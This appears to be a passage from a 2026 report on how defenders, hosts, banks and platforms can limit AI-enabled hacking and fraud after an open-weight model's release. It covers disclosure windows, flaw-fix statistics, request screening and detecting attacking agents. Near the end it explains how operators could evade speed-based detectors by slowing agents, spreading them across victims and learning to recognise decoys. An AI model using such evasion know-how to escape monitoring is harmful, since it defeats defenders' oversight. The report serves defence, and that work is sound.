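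In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) doubts that any rule for models can stop capable attackers. Rescorla argues that sophisticated users can already get enough help from open models, so policy should concentrate on limiting the damage they cause. Rescorla also wants trusted developers to keep making open-weight models, because a model from an untrusted developer may behave maliciously even on the user's own machine. The argument against relying on rules for models is hard to rebut for models already in circulation, but it is weaker for future ones, because an attacker who has GLM-5.3 today could do more with a better model next year.

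## What defenders and service providers can do after release

Rules for future models won't remove GLM-5.3 from the computers that already have it. But anyone attacking with a downloaded model still needs a weakness to exploit, a machine to run the model on and usually a way to collect money. Software developers and security teams can fix weaknesses, hosting companies can turn some customers away, and banks and platforms can make fraud less profitable.

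### The preparation window

So far, closed models have reached each new level of hacking skill first. AISI sees the months before open-weight models catch up as a window for defenders to prepare. For writing exploits, one such window opened on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing and gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had roughly closed by 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

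Those 143 days are short by the software industry's standards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that, by convention, people who find a flaw wait 90 days before publishing it, or until about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. If defenders found a flaw a month into the 143 days and the developer took the full 90 days to fix it, users would have about three weeks left to install the update.

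In *The Defender's Window*, an essay from 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urged companies to act quickly. He expected an open-weight model due at the end of the month, evidently GLM-5.3, to speed up attacks significantly. The essay's ten steps include rehearsing an attack, checking internet-facing systems first and letting agents draft fixes while people review the important ones.

When Brockman tried this on a personal website, ChatGPT found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour, though many probably weren't exploitable by themselves. A hospital couldn't safely let an agent change its systems that fast, because a mistake could interrupt patient care.

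OpenAI sells the kind of tools Brockman recommends, although the essay tells readers to consider competitors too. Brockman also admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' hacking abilities. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reported that the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks a few weeks earlier, but found no proof of a connection.

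### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In Glasswing's first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can't count all the fixes, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly repair their own software.

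Anthropic does publish figures for its own search of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

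Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. By May, they had fixed 75 of the 530 most serious ones, or 14%. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, but neither suggests that repairs are catching up with discoveries.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower total of 217 fixes. KIberblick traces the difference to Anthropic's public ledger, where only 217 findings have the status "fixed". The 629 figure covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report.

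VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. It takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers would also leave a flaw alone if users had installed the fix in time, so the low number isn't enough to tell whether the project found unimportant flaws or prevented attacks.

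VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, maintainers had received 3,225 of its reports without review by an outside firm, in some cases at their request. Skipping that review gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers to weed out the false ones.

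In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had fixes and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. The ledger partly addresses the second complaint because it contains a digital fingerprint of each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check these fingerprints against the details Anthropic publishes later.

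Companies repair their own code faster than volunteers repair open-source projects. Customers of Anthropic's scanning service used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks last spring. OpenAI reports that people have marked over 70,000 findings from its scanner as fixed since March. Both totals come from the companies selling the scanners, and they don't show how many of the flaws an attacker could have exploited.

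AI can also draft the repairs. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote a patch for each. The flaws could let an ordinary user gain greater control of a computer. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Linux's maintainers still have to decide whether each patch is correct, and a bad patch could break working computers.

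### From a fix to a protected computer

Anthropic estimated in May that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Most of the reported flaws had no fix at that point, so the average presumably left out the slowest cases. It also covers only the time until the maintainers finish the patch, not the time users take to install it. Anthropic warns that its count of fixes doesn't show how many users have installed them.

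jyn considers installation harder than writing the patches. Some critical systems need a technician on site, or an update in stages so that the service keeps running. Others are too old to benefit. As jyn puts it, a fix for Linux doesn't help a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because GLM-5.3 can turn a fix into a working exploit. Copy Fail was a Linux flaw that let ordinary users take over a computer. According to Vivian Voss, the kernel's security team learned of it on 23 March 2026, the fix entered the main version of Linux on 1 April, and the discoverers announced the flaw on 29 April. Anyone reading Linux's public code could therefore have studied the fix for four weeks before most users knew they needed it. GLM-5.3 took at most two days to produce each of its Firefox exploits.

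InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents are making such periods of secrecy less useful and that projects need to release fixes faster. Projects can also reveal less about the flaws they fix. Pogorelec's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 flaws in Java libraries without naming the libraries or rating the flaws. This gives attackers fewer clues, but users can't tell which updates are urgent.

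Other companies can sometimes protect users before they update. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections during two months of work on the PHP flaws before their disclosure in October. A company that filters traffic for many websites can block a known attack on all of them at once. This gives users time to update, but an attacker may find a variation that the filter doesn't block.

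### Help for organisations with few security staff

OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved organisations access to its models for defensive security work. In August, OpenAI introduced two levels of access, one for common defensive tasks and one that provides specialised models for more sensitive work (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). About 2,000 organisations and teams had approval by September.

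OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) then committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which the company wanted defenders to use within six months. It prioritises groups such as water and electricity suppliers, local governments and small banks. Much of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products, and the figure doesn't show how many systems will become safer. A water company with one overworked technician may need another technician more than a longer list of flaws, so the training and hands-on support could matter as much as the models.

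Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service meant to help defenders without giving them direct use of the company's strongest hacking model. The model scans a customer's code and returns findings and suggested fixes, but the customer can't ask it for an exploit. A description of a flaw in a popular open-source program would still be useful to an attacker, so the service's safety depends heavily on Anthropic making sure that customers scan only their own code. The company also offered $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software.

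### Official advice

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries jointly warned that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". According to Uren, they are concerned that AI enables less skilled attackers and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their defences, according to AISI.

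Anthropic points to controls that the NCSC and its American counterpart NIST already recommended, such as safer default settings, thorough logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. These controls protect a system even when a patch arrives late. In the documented attacks, multi-factor authentication might have stopped the ransomware affiliates who relied on reused passwords. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped Vapor Panda from using the stolen Greek server keys, which the owners needed to replace.

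Google reported in 2019 that adding a recovery phone number to an account blocked up to 100% of automated attacks and 99% of bulk phishing, but only 66% of targeted attacks. Agents could make this protection less effective by giving criminals the time to target each victim individually. Kimi K3.1 Pro sometimes got through the basic defences of a simulated company, so basic defences lower the risk without removing it.

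### What hosts and computing companies can stop

Attackers who don't run a model on their own hardware depend on somebody else's, which gives several kinds of company a chance to interfere:

| Measure | Whom it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model hosts screen requests | Customers whose requests are clearly criminal | Good cover stories and private copies |
| Model hosts check identities | Banned customers who open new accounts | Stolen identities and private copies |
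| GPU rental companies check identities | Known criminals who rent machines for a swarm | Front companies and privately owned hardware |
| Owners secure exposed model servers | People who hijack computing power | Attackers who pay for computing or own it |

Screening requests is difficult because, as Uren points out, a provider needs to know the user's intent, which the text may not reveal. Epoch AI truthfully described its attacks on Firefox as a security exercise, but a criminal could have given the hosts the same description.

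Hosts could ask customers for evidence to support their claims. For example, before letting an agent test a website, a host could require the customer to prove control of the site by placing a code on it. This would interfere little with a company testing its own systems, but it would be harder to apply to research on downloaded software. A criminal could also move to a less careful host.

GPU rental companies know less about what their customers are doing, because the customer runs the model and the company doesn't normally read the prompts. To the company, eight GPUs running an attack may look much like eight running a start-up's chatbot. Identity checks are therefore more likely to help investigators after an attack than to prevent it.

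Owners of exposed model servers can require a login, replace leaked keys and cap spending. They need to act quickly, given how many people were probing Symantec's decoy. But securing one server mainly protects its owner's budget as long as hijackers can find others.

All of these measures fail against someone who runs the model privately, but private hardware limits the size of an operation. Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion. A machine that read 1,000 tokens a second would need 16 days to read that many, longer than the group's 11-day campaign, though reusing stored calculations could shorten the time considerably. Provider checks should still make large swarms harder to run, at least for groups that can't afford a data centre, but they would do little to stop a single agent working slowly on a desktop computer.

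Police can also seize the servers that attackers use. Uren describes one action in which Operation Endgame, an international campaign against criminal malware services, took down 106 servers and domains. Such services often return after a takedown. The malware Bumblebee was back within five months of one in 2024, and SystemBC within three. But the criminals still lost time rebuilding. An agent's operator would too, because they could reload the model from a saved copy but would have to replace the servers and regain access to victims.

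### Detecting agents at the target

A company under attack can look for signs of agent behaviour on its own network. This works equally well whether the attacker's model is hosted or private. The most obvious sign is speed, since attackers using ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with about 40 for a person. Agents can also fail in ways that are easy to notice, as Storm-0940's did with their repeated lockouts.

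Ordinary administrative scripts are fast too. If a company ran 10,000 legitimate automated jobs a day and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would get 100 false alarms a day, perhaps for months before a real attack. They might then dismiss the real alarm, much as OpenAI's staff saw suspicious scanning in June and let the agents continue.

An operator can also slow the agents down. At 40 commands an hour, 1,500 commands would take 37.5 hours, which gives defenders more time to notice. But an operator attacking 200 organisations, each at that pace, would still issue 8,000 commands an hour. The operators behind the suspected North Korean scans of PHP servers also worked slowly. A detector based only on speed would miss a swarm that attacks each victim slowly.

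Decoys avoid some of these problems. A company can plant a false password or a server that no employee has a reason to use, so any use of it is suspicious, however quickly or slowly it happens. An agent told to try everything it finds may be especially likely to use a decoy, although a more capable agent could learn to recognise common ones.

AISI's cyber ranges don't show how well an agent can hide, because nobody there is watching for it. Detection helps only if someone responds in time, and Storm-0940 sometimes gained privileged access fast enough to finish overnight. At OpenAI, AI makes the first assessment of almost all security alerts, and Brockman wants to connect more of them to limited automatic responses. The system might, for example, disconnect one laptop immediately but wait for a person before shutting down a payment service. With too much automation, an attacker could set off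 false alarms to make a company disconnect its own systems.

### Making fraud less profitable

Where message filters fail, as they do with romance-baiting, banks and platforms can act on the payments and accounts that scammers need. The earlier estimate for the furniture delivery scam assumed that each fake profile lasted for 100 conversations and that the scammer kept 60% of the money. The table changes those two assumptions to show how much such action could matter.

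| Change | Cost per conversation | Kept per victim | Response rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.88 | $21 | 4.2% |
| Platforms block profiles after 50 conversations | $1.73 | $21 | 8.2% |
| Banks reduce the scammer's share to 40% | $0.88 | $14 | 6.3% |
| Both | $1.73 | $14 | 12.4% |

At the assumed 5% response rate, either change would turn the scam's small profit into a loss, even though the model costs the same. This is only a calculation, and real scammers would adapt, perhaps by asking for more money or by dropping small scams to concentrate on investment fraud, where one payment can cover the cost of hundreds of profiles.

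Delaying a payment gives the bank time to investigate and the victim time to talk to someone else. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to an extra 72 hours. Delays should work best against scams that depend on panic, such as a call claiming that a relative is in jail. A romance-baiting victim who has trusted the scammer for months may still insist on paying three days later. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, so banks can't hold every large payment.

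Banks can also check who is asking for the money. At one Glasswing partner, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone took over a customer's e-mail account and made fake phone calls. In such cases the bank can ring the customer on a number it already has. Phone companies can check that callers have the right to use the number they display, but this doesn't reveal whether the voice is cloned. Some scammers avoid the phone companies' checks. Uren mentions a man sentenced to four years in prison for organising a scheme that sent fraudulent texts from equipment driven around London.

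To limit mass account creation, platforms can restrict how many accounts share a phone or payment card and make new accounts wait before messaging strangers. They can go further by checking identities. From September 2026, initially in some countries, apps in Google Play and six other Android stores had to come from verified developers. This could make it harder for scammers to replace a fake investment app after it is removed, though they can still use a website. Scammers can also buy or rent accounts from real people, as they already do with bank accounts, so platforms have to keep monitoring accounts that pass the first check.
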